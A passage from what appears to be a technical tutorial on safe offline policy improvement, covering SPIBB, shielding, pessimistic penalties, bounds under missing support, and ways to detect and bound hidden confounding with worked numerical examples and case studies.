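Rmax is the largest single reward, n is the number of logged sequences, and α′ is the error rate set aside for estimating the baseline. In the ten-state example, with 10,000 sequences and α′ = 0.01, the extra slack is about 0.125. The slack depends on the number of sequences because steps within a sequence are not independent. Changing the threshold does not reduce it.

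They tested this on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, where neither theorem strictly applies. The table gives the share of 1,000 logs from which each method learned a policy better than the true baseline. For this test, they estimated the baseline with a neural network trained to predict the logged actions.

| Method | Baseline | 3,000 logged steps | 10,000 logged steps |
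|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | known | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | estimated | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft SPIBB | known | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft SPIBB | estimated | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary deep learning method | not used | 0.1% | 7.6% |

At 3,000 steps, even the better method with an estimated baseline failed on about a quarter of the logs, which is too many for a team that would accept a 5% error rate.

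When people produced the log, copying their action frequencies can fail to reproduce the baseline. In a state that never appears in the log, the frequency estimate defaults to equal probabilities for all actions, so a system that copies it would act at random. Copying frequencies also loses whatever the staff knew but did not record. If staff chose B for the 20% of cases where they could see it would work, a machine that picks B at random 20% of the time does not reproduce the baseline's value. Where data are thin, the safer way to keep the baseline is to leave those decisions with the people or system that made them before.

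### Adding a limit on dangerous outcomes

SPIBB compares the new policy with the baseline, so its guarantee allows the new policy to be as dangerous as the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state. The user must supply a set of unsafe states, a set of target states and a map of which transitions are possible, while the transition probabilities come from the log.

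The construction puts an interval around each transition probability, with a margin of √( ln(2/α_T) / (2N) ), where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state and α_T is the error rate allotted to one transition. With 100 records and α_T = 0.001, the margin is about 0.19. For each action, a solver then finds the probability of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. The shield removes an action if this probability is at most 1 − θ, where θ is a risk limit the user sets. It also removes the action from the baseline and divides its probability equally among the permitted actions. SPIBB then runs on the remaining actions.

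Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per setting on four simulated tasks, with and without the shield. The shielded versions did better on small logs, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and the difference mostly disappeared as the logs grew. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size.

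This assurance differs from a certificate of improvement. The improvement guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline, which can be worse than the original if the shield removes risky but rewarding actions. The safety guarantee covers one action at a time and ignores risk already taken, so a policy that accepts a risk just under θ at several steps can exceed θ over the full sequence. Three of the four tasks used θ = 0.2, and the intervals held with 90% confidence. The theorem also assumes every state has at least one action that passes. When none did, the software allowed the actions closest to passing, and the theorem no longer applied.

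The shield is still useful when support is missing, because an action with few records has wide intervals and tends to fail the worst-case test. The information about unsafe states and possible transitions comes from outside the log, and an error in it would undermine the guarantee no matter how many records the log contains.

### Penalizing uncertainty

Instead of forbidding changes, a search can subtract an allowance for error from each policy's estimated value and pick the highest result. Researchers call this pessimism. For single decisions, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, choose the policy π that maximizes

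> estimated value(π) − R(π)

where R(π) is large enough that, with high probability, every estimate in the set of policies is within its own R(π) of the truth. The guarantee follows in three steps. The chosen policy's true value is at least its penalized estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the penalized estimate of the best policy in the set, because the search picked the maximum. And the best policy's penalized estimate is at most 2R(best) below its true value. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by no more than 2R(best).

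The best policy is the only one whose uncertainty affects this bound. Without the penalty, a search can choose a poor policy whose value happened to be greatly overestimated, so the search's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the set. Suppose the best policy's actions always have a propensity of at least 0.2, while some other action has a propensity of 0.001. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for an unpenalized search is about √(0.2/0.001) ≈ 14 times as large. Jin and colleagues also treat logs from systems that learned while collecting data and gradually stopped trying some actions. The guarantee still holds if the abandoned actions were the poor ones.

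In this sense, the method needs support only for the best policy. The result concerns how good the learned policy will be and does not help with a candidate already proposed. If a candidate would take an action with propensity zero in any logged context, the method sets that candidate's estimated value to minus infinity. In the altered example, this eliminates "always B", whatever the value of q. The restricted candidate remains eligible because its propensities are at least 0.2. If q were 0.9, the best policy would be "always B" at 0.675. If a pessimistic search selected the restricted candidate instead, its value would be 0.10 lower but still higher than the baseline's.

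No one can check the condition in advance either, because the best policy is unknown. In a more useful version of the theorem, the learned policy falls short of any other policy in the set by at most twice that other policy's penalty. If the set includes the baseline, the learned policy can therefore be worse than the baseline by at most twice the baseline's penalty, which is similar to SPIBB's guarantee.

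A bound that holds for every policy at once is also a valid lower bound for the chosen one, so in principle the team could certify the result without splitting the data. In practice, the constants in the theorem make the penalties too large for logs of ordinary size. In the original example, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the set contains only "always A" and "always B", the penalty is about 1.28 for B and 0.64 for A. The penalized values are −0.68 for B and −0.14 for A, so the search would pick A, the worse action. Reducing B's penalty to 0.05 would take more than nine million records. Jin and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which gives a sensible search but removes the guarantee. As with SPIBB, the certificate then has to come from a test on separate records.

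For sequences of decisions, the simplest penalty subtracts κ/√N from the reward of an action with N records, where κ is a constant the analyst chooses. Performance was sensitive to κ in the 2019 grid experiments. The method worked very well at κ = 0.003, behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002, and at 0.004 stayed where data were plentiful and ignored the goal. Scholl and colleagues found that the best κ was 0.05 on one task and 2 on another. They could search for it because they could compute each policy's true value, which a team with only a log cannot do.

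Scholl and colleagues also tested DUIPI, a method from 2010 that estimates how errors in the fitted model affect each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the resulting standard deviation from that value. The original version sometimes chose actions with no records at all. They had to add a rule setting the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible, which improved the results greatly. A penalty based on estimated variance therefore still needs an explicit ban on unsupported actions.

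The table compares DUIPI with the corrected soft version of SPIBB on Wet Chicken, where the baseline scores 29.5. Each cell gives the guaranteed score, followed by the average over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

| Logged steps | Corrected soft SPIBB | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.5 / 29.7 | 26.5 / 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 / 30.9 | 29.5 / 30.1 |
| 500,000 | 21.5 / 33.7 | 37.2 / 37.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.5 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 38.0 |

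With soft SPIBB, more data improve the policy but not its guarantee, which stays 8 points below the baseline because the analyst fixed ε in advance. DUIPI's guarantee rises clearly above the baseline by 500,000 steps, on a problem with only 125 state-action pairs. That guarantee is approximate because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between errors. All the bounds held in every run. In the broader comparison, methods that penalize tended to do better on average. Methods that restrict the policy did better, particularly with little data, in the worst 1%, which matters more for a certificate than the average does.

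### Bounding outcomes nobody has seen

Sometimes restricting the candidate leaves no new policy to deploy. If a fixed rule made every past decision, each context has records of only one action. SPIBB would return the rule unchanged, and the pessimistic search would rule out every alternative. The team can improve on the rule only by assuming something about the missing outcomes.

The weakest assumption is that outcomes stay within their possible range. This gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.70 for "always B", which is the simplest form of partial identification. The interval contains the baseline's 0.515, so this assumption alone is not enough to certify an improvement. Based on the point estimates, the team would also have to assume that q is at least 0.26. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence raises that minimum to about 0.32.

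A smoothness assumption narrows the interval by saying that similar contexts have similar outcomes. Suppose each context in the example has a score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the old rule barred B above 0.75. Suppose also that B succeeded 60% of the time at every score where the baseline tried it. A limit L on how fast B's success rate can change with the score then implies that, at a score s above 0.75, the rate is between

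> 0.60 − L × (s − 0.75) and 0.60 + L × (s − 0.75)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. Averaging over the barred contexts gives these bounds, before sampling error:

| Limit L on the slope | Range for q | Range for the gain of "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.475 to 0.725 | 0.054 to 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.84 | 0.023 to 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.24 to 0.89 | −0.005 to 0.158 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | −0.065 to 0.185 |

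With L = 2, the success rate may fall by up to 20 percentage points for every 0.1 of score, and "always B" still does better, but at L = 3 it might not. Reporting the largest L at which the conclusion holds is more informative than defending a single value.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) developed this approach for general contexts in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They split the candidate policy's value into a part with support, which standard methods can estimate, and a part without it. For the part without support, they find the highest and lowest averages that any function satisfying the slope limit could produce given the data. As Jin and colleagues point out, the method evaluates a given policy and does not search for one. It therefore better suits a team that already has a candidate to certify.

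If the logged data show B's success rate changing faster than L somewhere in the supported range, L is too small. But a flat success rate below 0.75 does not establish that the rate is flat above 0.75, and the barred contexts may differ in the way that led someone to write the rule. The bounds also depend on the choice of distance. With several recorded covariates, the analyst has to decide how large a difference in age counts as much as a given difference in income.

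Restricting the form of the outcome model can remove the interval. Suppose two yes-or-no factors divide the contexts in the altered example into four groups of 2,500, and the rule barred B where both were present.

| | Second factor absent | Second factor present |
|---|---|---|
| First factor absent | B succeeds 70% | B succeeds 50% |
| First factor present | B succeeds 60% | B never tried |

If the factors have additive effects, B's success rate in the last group is 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.70 = 0.40, and the gain from "always B" is 0.035. If A also succeeds half the time in every group, the 95% lower bound on that gain is about 0.011, so "always B" would pass certification. The restricted candidate has a lower bound of 0.046 from the same records, without assuming additivity.

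The team cannot test the assumption with these three groups, because an additive model with three free parameters fits any three success rates perfectly. If having both factors lowered B's success rate by a further 14 points, the improvement would vanish. The team could check whether A's success rates are additive, since A has records in all four groups, but B might behave differently. With more factors and more supported groups, the log would rule out some models, but it would still contain no outcomes for B in the barred group.

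### Two studies of fixed rules

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) studied a risk assessment that American courts use before trial. It turns facts about an arrested person, such as age and previous convictions, into risk scores and a recommendation for the judge. The scoring rule is deterministic, so two people with the same recorded facts always get the same scores. The data came from a field experiment that randomized whether the judge received the assessment but did not randomize the scores.

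Their method considers every outcome model that fits the data and satisfies a chosen restriction, such as a slope limit or additive effects. For each candidate rule, it finds the model under which that rule does worst compared with the existing one, then selects the rule with the best worst case. Keeping the existing rule gives a difference of zero, because its outcomes are in the data. If the restriction is true, the selected rule is therefore no worse than the existing one, apart from sampling error. When the restriction is too weak to show that any change is safe, the method keeps the existing rule.

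They found that some parts of the assessment could safely classify people as lower risk, under a wide range of assumptions about the relative costs of crime and detention. For several other parts, the data were not informative enough to support any change. The conclusion depends on both the outcome model and those costs, because a policy's value combines harms that people weigh differently.

In *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022) used a weaker kind of extrapolation. In a regression discontinuity design, everyone on one side of a cutoff receives a treatment and nobody on the other side does. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff shows the treatment's effect there, but not whether a much higher or lower cutoff would be better. They applied their method to a Colombian student loan program in which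 eligibility depended on a test score and the cutoff differed between regions.

The different cutoffs supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose one region lends to students who score above 50 and another to those above 60. At a score of 55, only the first region has students with loans, and 70% of them enroll in college. Above 60, both regions lend, and enrollment is 5 percentage points higher in the first. If that difference stayed the same at lower scores, 65% of the second region's students at 55 would enroll if they had a loan. Zhang and colleagues instead limit how fast the difference can change with the score. If it can change by at most one percentage point per point of score, the second region's enrollment rate with loans at 55 is between 60% and 70%. If 55% of those students enroll without a loan, lending to them raises enrollment by at least 5 percentage points.

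As before, the method picks the cutoffs with the best worst-case result relative to the existing ones. Allowing the difference between regions to change faster with the score widens the bounds, so fewer changes to the cutoffs can be certified as safe. A limit on how fast this difference changes is easier to examine than a slope limit on a single group, because the analyst can see how the difference changes at scores where both regions lend. The limit remains an assumption at scores where only one region lends, and where no region lends there is no comparison to extrapolate from.

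A known deterministic rule has an advantage over human decisions because the recorded facts fully determine the action. No unrecorded factor, such as someone's private judgment about who would benefit, can have influenced the action and distorted the outcomes on each side of a cutoff. In the running example, staff chose between A and B in the 7,500 contexts where both have records, so the restricted candidate's lower bound of 0.046 still depends on the assumption that staff knew nothing relevant beyond what they recorded.

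## Judging whether hidden confounders are present and how strong they are

A team should start by examining how the service made its decisions to find out whether staff acted on something they did not record. If software chose each action at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded inputs, this protects against hidden confounding as well as a known fixed rule does. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that anyone who controls the assignment can rule out hidden confounding by design. For records of ordinary practice, they call the assumption of no hidden confounding "fundamentally unverifiable".

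### Overrides, unlogged inputs and deleted fields

Staff overrides can undo this protection even when they are rare. In the version of the running example with 5,500 easy and 4,500 hard cases, the choice between A and B makes no difference. Suppose software assigned B at random with probability 0.2, giving B 1,100 easy cases and 900 hard ones. Staff then moved 400 easy cases from A to B and 400 hard cases from B to A. They overrode only 8% of decisions but produced the log that supports a false gain of 0.08. B still makes up 20% of decisions, so comparing action frequencies with the stored propensities would not reveal the problem. The log has to record both the software's choice and the final action.

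Software can also use an input that nobody logged, or that someone later deleted for privacy reasons. The damage then depends on which propensities survive. Suppose the software itself saw the difficulty of each case and chose B with probability 3/11 in easy cases and 1/9 in hard ones. If each record keeps the probability that the software used, the weighted estimate for "always B" is correct even without the difficulty field:

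> (1,050 × 11/3 + 150 × 9) / 10,000 = (3,850 + 1,350) / 10,000 = 0.52

This works because the stored probabilities reflect every input the software used. If the team re-estimates them from the remaining fields, it gets 0.2 for every case, which leads to the false value of 0.60. To check for missing inputs, the team can run the logged contexts through the version of the software in use at the time. If the results differ from the stored probabilities, the log is missing something the software used.

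When people made the logged decisions, the team has to ask what information those people had that the log lacks. Kallus and Zhou note that insurance claims contain diagnostic codes but omit the medical history and notes on severity that may influence a doctor's choice. Electronic medical records include more of this information, which makes the assumption of no hidden confounding more plausible but still doubtful. Sometimes nobody collected the relevant field. Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, give the example of patients' race, which American hospitals did not routinely record before 2010. They also describe doctors who unintentionally favor patients with better access to care when prescribing a new drug, so the drug looks more effective than it is. If doctors instead give a drug to their sickest patients, it looks less effective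 than it is, and the team could reject a real improvement.

### Why the log alone cannot settle the question

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a difference between two averages. For a hidden factor u and action B, they are

> observed success rate = Σᵤ P(success | B, u) × P(u | B)
>
> success rate if every case received B = Σᵤ P(success | B, u) × P(u)

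Easy cases make up 75% of B records but only 55% of all cases, and the rest are hard. The observed rate for B is therefore 0.60, while the rate under "always B" is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.52.

A second service might have no hidden factor, with B really succeeding in 60% of cases and A in 50%. If difficulty in the first service is unrelated to the recorded context, both services produce any given log with the same probability. A statistical test uses only the log, so it raises an alarm equally often for both. A test with a 5% false alarm rate on the unconfounded service will detect the confounding in only 5% of logs from the confounded one, however many records there are. Any useful check therefore needs an experiment or an assumption from outside the log.

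### Where records and experiments disagreed

The best-known disagreement concerns hormone therapy after menopause. Observational research suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, as Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005) recount in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*. The Women's Health Initiative then ran a randomized trial of combined estrogen and progestin in 16,608 women, alongside an observational study of 53,054. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* compares the trial's result with a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies. The meta-analysis put the relative risk of heart disease under the combined therapy at 0.66, but the trial found a hazard ratio (the relative rate of new cases) of 1.29, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.63. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. The review *Menopausal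 Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* attributes the decision to an unfavorable overall balance of risks and benefits, with more cardiovascular disease and more cancers.

Hidden confounding may explain less of this gap than it first seems to. In the Initiative's own observational study, Prentice and colleagues found age-adjusted hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots that were 39–48% lower than the trial's. After they also adjusted for confounding and for how long each woman had used the therapy, the two studies roughly agreed, though some difference remained for stroke. The commentary *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that duration mattered because the therapy raised the risk mainly in the first years of use, and most current users in the observational studies were already past that period when the studies began.

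A service log can have the same fault if it lists customers by the action they are receiving now, because customers for whom B failed quickly may already have left. Γ is the wrong tool for this error because the error comes from missing records.

The women in the two kinds of study also differed. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that the trial's relative risk of heart disease was 0.89 for women within ten years of menopause, 1.22 for those at 10–19 years and 1.71 for those at 20 years or more. If the women in observational studies had started therapy earlier, part of the gap between the two kinds of study reflects a real difference in the therapy's effect.

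In advertising, the hidden confounder is often the customer's existing intention to buy. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran field experiments at the online marketplace eBay and found that paid search ads returned a fraction of what conventional non-experimental methods estimated. Ads shown to people searching for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit. For other search terms, the ads influenced new and infrequent users, but most of the spending went on frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not change, and the average return was negative.

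Here too, something other than confounding could contribute. The brand-ad result covers only short-term benefits, so the ads may still build loyalty slowly. Seasonal change can also distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (2015) reports that clicks from the search engine MSN were 5.6% lower after eBay suspended its brand ads there, then uses clicks from Google, where the ads had continued, to correct for seasonal factors.

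Facebook used software to choose who saw each ad, and it had unusually rich data. Gordon and Moakler (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analyzed 663 large experiments on the platform and tried to recover their results without using the randomization. They had more than 5,000 features per user. For outcomes at three stages of the path to a purchase, a machine-learning method gave median lifts (percentage increases caused by the ads) of 83%, 58% and 24%. A method that matched users with similar propensities gave 173%, 176% and 64%. Gordon and Moakler concluded that they could not reliably estimate a campaign's effect from such data. Hidden confounding cannot fully explain this failure, because the two methods used the same features and their results still differed by a factor of two or three. At least one method must also have adjusted badly for the recorded features.

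### Checks that use outside information

A negative control is an outcome that the action could not have affected. Suppose the log shows whether each customer's previous request succeeded, which today's choice between A and B cannot have changed. If 80% of customers with easy cases had a previous success and 20% of those with hard cases did, the previous success rate is 65% among B records and 50% among A records. The difference is about 12 standard errors, so staff must have been choosing B for a different kind of customer. The check cannot detect a hidden factor that has no influence on the control. If difficulty had depended only on today's request, the previous success rates would have matched and the team would have seen nothing wrong. A difference can also be a false alarm if it comes from something that does not affect today's outcome.

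Comparing the log with a small randomized sample is more direct. In the log, B appears 10 percentage points better than A. If the true advantage is zero and the team randomizes 400 cases equally between A and B, the standard error of the difference between the trial and log estimates is about 5.1 percentage points. The team then has only about an even chance of detecting the discrepancy at the 5% level. With 2,000 cases, the chance rises to about 97%. But if B really were 10 points better, a trial of 2,000 cases would usually be enough to certify "always B" without the log. The log is more useful when the trial covers only some contexts, or when the candidate policy treats many kinds of context differently.

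Teams can also compare several sites or periods. If there is no hidden confounding and the sites handle similar cases, B should succeed equally often at each site in the same recorded context. Suppose a second site with the same mix of easy and hard cases assigned B at random. B would succeed in 52% of cases there and 60% at the first site, and the difference would show the selection at the first site. If staff at both sites preferred B for easy cases to the same degree, the rates would match and the comparison would not detect the confounding. A difference between periods is hard to interpret because B's effect may have changed.

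### A lower bound on Γ from trial data

Most such tests ask whether there is any hidden confounding at all. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, object that, with enough data, these tests reject studies whose confounding is negligible. They use a randomized trial to find a minimum for Γ, the largest factor by which hidden confounders multiply or divide the odds of an action. The procedure is:

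1. Estimate the average effect of the action from the trial.
2. For a given Γ, compute from the observational data the range of average effects that hidden confounding of that strength would allow.
3. Test whether the trial's estimate is compatible with that range, allowing for sampling error in both.
4. Start at Γ = 1 and increase it until the test no longer rejects. That value is a lower bound on the true Γ, with confidence 1 − α in large samples.

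In the easy and hard cases, the overall odds of B are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. They are 0.375 for easy cases and 0.125 for hard ones. Difficulty therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 or divides them by 2, so the true Γ is 2. A perfect trial would find no difference between A and B. The range computed from the log first includes zero at Γ = 1.25, where B could succeed in as few as 50% of the cases that received A, and A in as many as 60% of the cases that received B:

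> always B: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52
>
> always A: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52

The lower bound would therefore be 1.25 even with unlimited data. It is below 2 because the range allows for a hidden factor that predicts outcomes as well as possible, whereas difficulty predicts them only partly. De Bartolomeis and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with a true Γ of 5. The test was valid in every setting, but the lower bound was rather loose. It was closer to 5 when the hidden factor was more strongly correlated with the outcome.

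They then applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative and compared each lower bound with the tipping value from the observational data. If the lower bound exceeds the tipping value, the confounding is strong enough to overturn the study's conclusion.

| Outcome and women included | Tipping value | Lower bound on Γ | Confounding could overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
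| Heart disease, no previous users | 1.017 | 1.009 | Not shown |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke, no previous users | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

A test for any confounding rejected all four analyses. De Bartolomeis and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method passed the heart disease analysis that excluded previous users. That analysis's finding would still be a poor basis for a certificate, because a hidden factor that changed the odds of treatment by 2% would be enough to overturn it.

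The method assumes that the average effect in each recorded context is the same in the trial and the observational data. If it is not, the test counts the difference as confounding. The method also misses biases that cancel out on average, and confounding can be arbitrarily strong in contexts the trial did not cover. The main limitation for certification is that the method gives only a lower bound on Γ. That can show that a log is too confounded to use, but issuing a certificate requires an upper bound.

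### Setting Γ from a known covariate

The usual way to choose an upper limit is to suppose that no hidden factor matters more than the factors in the log. The team treats each recorded covariate in turn as if it were hidden:

1. Estimate each record's odds of receiving B from all the covariates.
2. Estimate them again without one covariate.
3. Divide the larger odds by the smaller for each record, and note the largest ratio.
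4. Repeat for the other covariates, and use the largest result as Γ.

Suppose the log in the running example also recorded whether a case was urgent.

| Cases | B decisions | A decisions | Odds of B | Change when urgency is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (2,600) | 600 | 2,000 | 0.300 | factor of 1.20 |
| Not urgent (7,400) | 1,400 | 6,000 | 0.233 | factor of 1.07 |
| All (10,000) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.250 | |

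If B succeeds in 60% of cases and A in 50%, whether or not the case is urgent, the tipping value for "always B" is still 1.25 before sampling error. With urgency as the only benchmark, the team would set Γ to 1.2, which is below the tipping value, and might issue the certificate. But the same log could come from a service where the hidden factor was difficulty, which has a Γ of 2, and where the true gain from "always B" would be zero.

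De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that the true strength of hidden confounding can differ arbitrarily from the calibrated strength, and that no theorem connects the two, even with infinite data. In practice, the unrecorded factors may also be the influential ones, because staff are most likely to depart from the usual action for a reason the form has no field for.

The calculation can also understate the strength of recorded factors. If the log contains both age and years since retirement, dropping one changes the odds very little because the other carries much of the same information, so it is better to drop related covariates together. Hidden factors can also combine. Two factors as strong as urgency, acting independently on the odds, could change them by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, which is above the tipping value.

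The calibrated value can also be too high, because Γ measures influence on the action alone. A covariate, such as a nearby office that stocks only B, may strongly affect the choice of B without affecting success. A hidden factor of that kind would not cause confounding, so using such a covariate as the benchmark could block a sound certificate. Reporting the tipping value with the ratios for several named covariates is more informative, because people who know the service can then judge whether a stronger unrecorded factor is likely.

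### Instruments

Some kinds of extra data let the team estimate the effect without assuming a value for Γ. One kind is an instrument, a variable that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and has no connection with the hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an algorithm could wrongly learn that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change ticket prices but are unrelated to how many people want to travel, so the changes in sales that follow changes in fuel costs show the effect of price.

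In the example with overrides, the software's original random choice is an instrument, provided the log kept it. Staff gave B to 80% of the 2,000 cases for which the software chose B, and to 5% of the other 8,000. The estimated effect of B is

> (success rate where the software chose B − success rate where it chose A) / (0.80 − 0.05)

Both success rates are 52%, so the estimate is correctly zero, with a standard error of about 0.017. If the software's choice had changed the use of B by only 5 percentage points, the standard error would be 0.25 and the estimate would be too imprecise to be useful.

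We can use the log to check whether an instrument changes the action, but not to establish that it affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose cases assigned to B also went to the front of the queue, and faster handling raised their success rate by 1.5 percentage points. The estimated effect would be 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, although B has no effect. With the weaker instrument, the same flaw would produce an estimate of 0.30. Shao warns that these strong assumptions may not hold in real applications.

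The estimate also covers only some of the cases. Assuming staff never reversed the software's choice just to contradict it, the ratio measures the average effect in cases where the final action followed that choice. Another 20% of cases would have received A whatever the software chose. "Always B" would change those cases too, and staff probably had a reason for withholding B. To certify "always B", the team would have to assume that B works equally well in those cases or allow for a range of outcomes in them.

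### Proxy variables

A proxy is a recorded variable that partly reflects the hidden confounder. Treating it as an ordinary covariate removes only part of the bias. In the easy and hard cases, adjusting for the previous request's success lowers the estimate for "always B" from 0.60 to about 0.576, still above the true 0.52.

With a second proxy, the team can work out how much the first one understates the difference. Suppose each customer said beforehand whether they expected an easy case, and 80% of those with easy cases and 20% of those with hard ones said yes. Among the B records, the log would contain these rates:

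| Customer expected an easy case | Success with B | Previous request succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 66.9% | 75.4% |
| No | 47.1% | 45.7% |

Between these groups, a difference of one point in previous success goes with a difference of 0.667 points in success with B. Previous requests succeeded for 65% of customers in the B records and 53% of all customers, so the corrected estimate is

> 0.60 − 0.667 × (0.65 − 0.53) = 0.52

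The correction is right only if, among cases of the same difficulty, the previous result is unrelated to both the customer's expectation and the choice of action. The expectation must also have no link with today's success beyond what difficulty and the action explain. Each proxy must vary with difficulty and have at least as many levels as difficulty does. Two yes-or-no proxies can correct for easy and hard cases, but in general they can't distinguish three or more levels of difficulty.

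The first condition is doubtful here because a successful last request may itself lead customers to expect an easy case. The two groups would then differ more in previous success without differing more in today's success. The ratio would fall below 0.667 and the correction would be too small, so the team could still certify an improvement that doesn't exist.

### Trials that omit part of the context

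A randomized trial identifies a candidate policy's value if it covers the same population, tries the relevant actions and records every covariate the policy uses. Older trials often lack one of those covariates, and a large log that records them all does not always make up for the omission. Joshi and colleagues consider a policy that uses two sets of covariates, a log that records both, and two trials that each record only one set. They prove that even unlimited data from all three sources does not, in general, identify the policy's value.

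The sources do give useful bounds when the team combines them. Suppose a trial finds that B succeeds in 60% of cases overall but did not record whether customers were new. The candidate gives B to new customers and leaves the others to the staff. In the log, 10% of cases involve returning customers, and staff gave B to a fifth of these, with a 60% success rate. At most, the returning customers' share of the trial's 0.60 consists of their observed successes with B (0.012 of all cases) plus every returning customer who received A (0.08). New customers must account for the rest:

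> 0.60 − 0.012 − 0.08 = 0.508 of all cases
>
> success rate of B among new customers ≥ 0.508 / 0.9 ≈ 0.564

If staff succeed with 52% of returning customers, as they do overall, the candidate's value is at least 0.508 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.56, a gain of at least 0.04 before sampling error. The successes recorded in the log alone would guarantee only a 12% success rate for B among new customers. The trial alone would guarantee about 56%, slightly less than the two sources together, because every returning customer in it might have succeeded with B. If returning customers made up 20% of cases, the combined lower bound on the gain would fall to zero.

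An artificial example in the 2023 technical report by Joshi and colleagues bounds the share of cases that have a particular context and would succeed under a given action. The true share is 0.81. The log alone gives a lower bound of 0.405, adding one of two trials raises it to 0.765, and adding both raises it to 0.805. These bounds need no value for Γ, but they assume that the trial and the log describe the same population. If the trial enrolled customers who respond unusually well to B, its 60% would be too high for the service, and the certified gain could be false.

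## Worst-case bounds for single decisions under hidden confounding

A team with no suitable trial, instrument or pair of proxies can still assume a limit Γ on the strength of hidden confounding and compute the lowest value the candidate policy could have under that limit. If this lowest value exceeds the baseline's value, the certificate holds for any confounding within the limit. The candidate's value is only partially identified, so more records give more precise estimates of the ends of its range but do not close the gap between them.

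### The marginal sensitivity model

Write b(a|x) for the propensity given the recorded context, as before, and b(a|x,u) for the propensity given a hidden factor u as well. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, assumes that for every action, context and hidden factor

> 1/Γ ≤ odds( b(a|x,u) ) / odds( b(a|x) ) ≤ Γ

where odds(p) = p / (1 − p). At Γ = 1 the hidden factor has no influence on the action.

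In the running example, the recorded odds of B are 0.25. At Γ = 2, the true odds could be from 0.125 to 0.5, so the true propensity could be from 1/9 to 1/3. The version with easy and hard cases just fits within this range, because staff chose B for 3/11 of the easy cases and 1/9 of the hard ones.

Paul Rosenbaum's older model also uses the symbol Γ, but for a limit on the odds ratio between two cases with the same recorded context. Difficulty has a Γ of 0.375 / 0.125 = 3 in Rosenbaum's model and 2 in Tan's. Kallus and Zhou warn that values of Γ are not comparable between the two models, so a team that borrows a value from published work should check which model it came from.

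Importance weighting divides by the propensity, so a limit on the odds becomes a limit on the weights. If w = 1 / b(a|x) is the usual weight, the true weight lies between

> 1 + (w − 1) / Γ and 1 + (w − 1) × Γ

At Γ = 2, the true weight could be anywhere from 3 to 9 for a B record weighted 5, and from 1.125 to 1.5 for an A record weighted 1.25.

The true weights of the B records in a context must also add up to the number of cases in that context, apart from sampling error. A B record with a true propensity of 1/8 has a weight of eight because it stands for eight similar cases, itself and seven that received A, and together the B records must stand for every case in the context.

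### The lower bound on "always B"

The worst case gives B's successes as little weight as possible and its failures as much as possible. At Γ = 2, the 1,200 successes get a weight of 3 each and account for 3,600 cases. The 800 failures must account for the other 6,400, so they get a weight of 8 each, which is within the limit of 9. The lowest possible value of "always B" is therefore 3,600 / 10,000 = 0.36.

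We can reach the same figure by looking at the 8,000 cases that received A. Under the model, no type of case can be more than Γ times as common among them as among the B records, or less than 1/Γ times as common. B succeeded in 60% of its own cases, so it would have succeeded in at least 0.60/Γ of the A cases. It would have failed in at most 0.40 × Γ of them. Both limits apply, so

> lowest value of "always B" = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × max( 0.60/Γ, 1 − 0.40 × Γ )

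This lower bound is sharp, meaning that no higher one is valid. This is because some hidden factor within the limit would produce exactly this log and a value equal to the bound.

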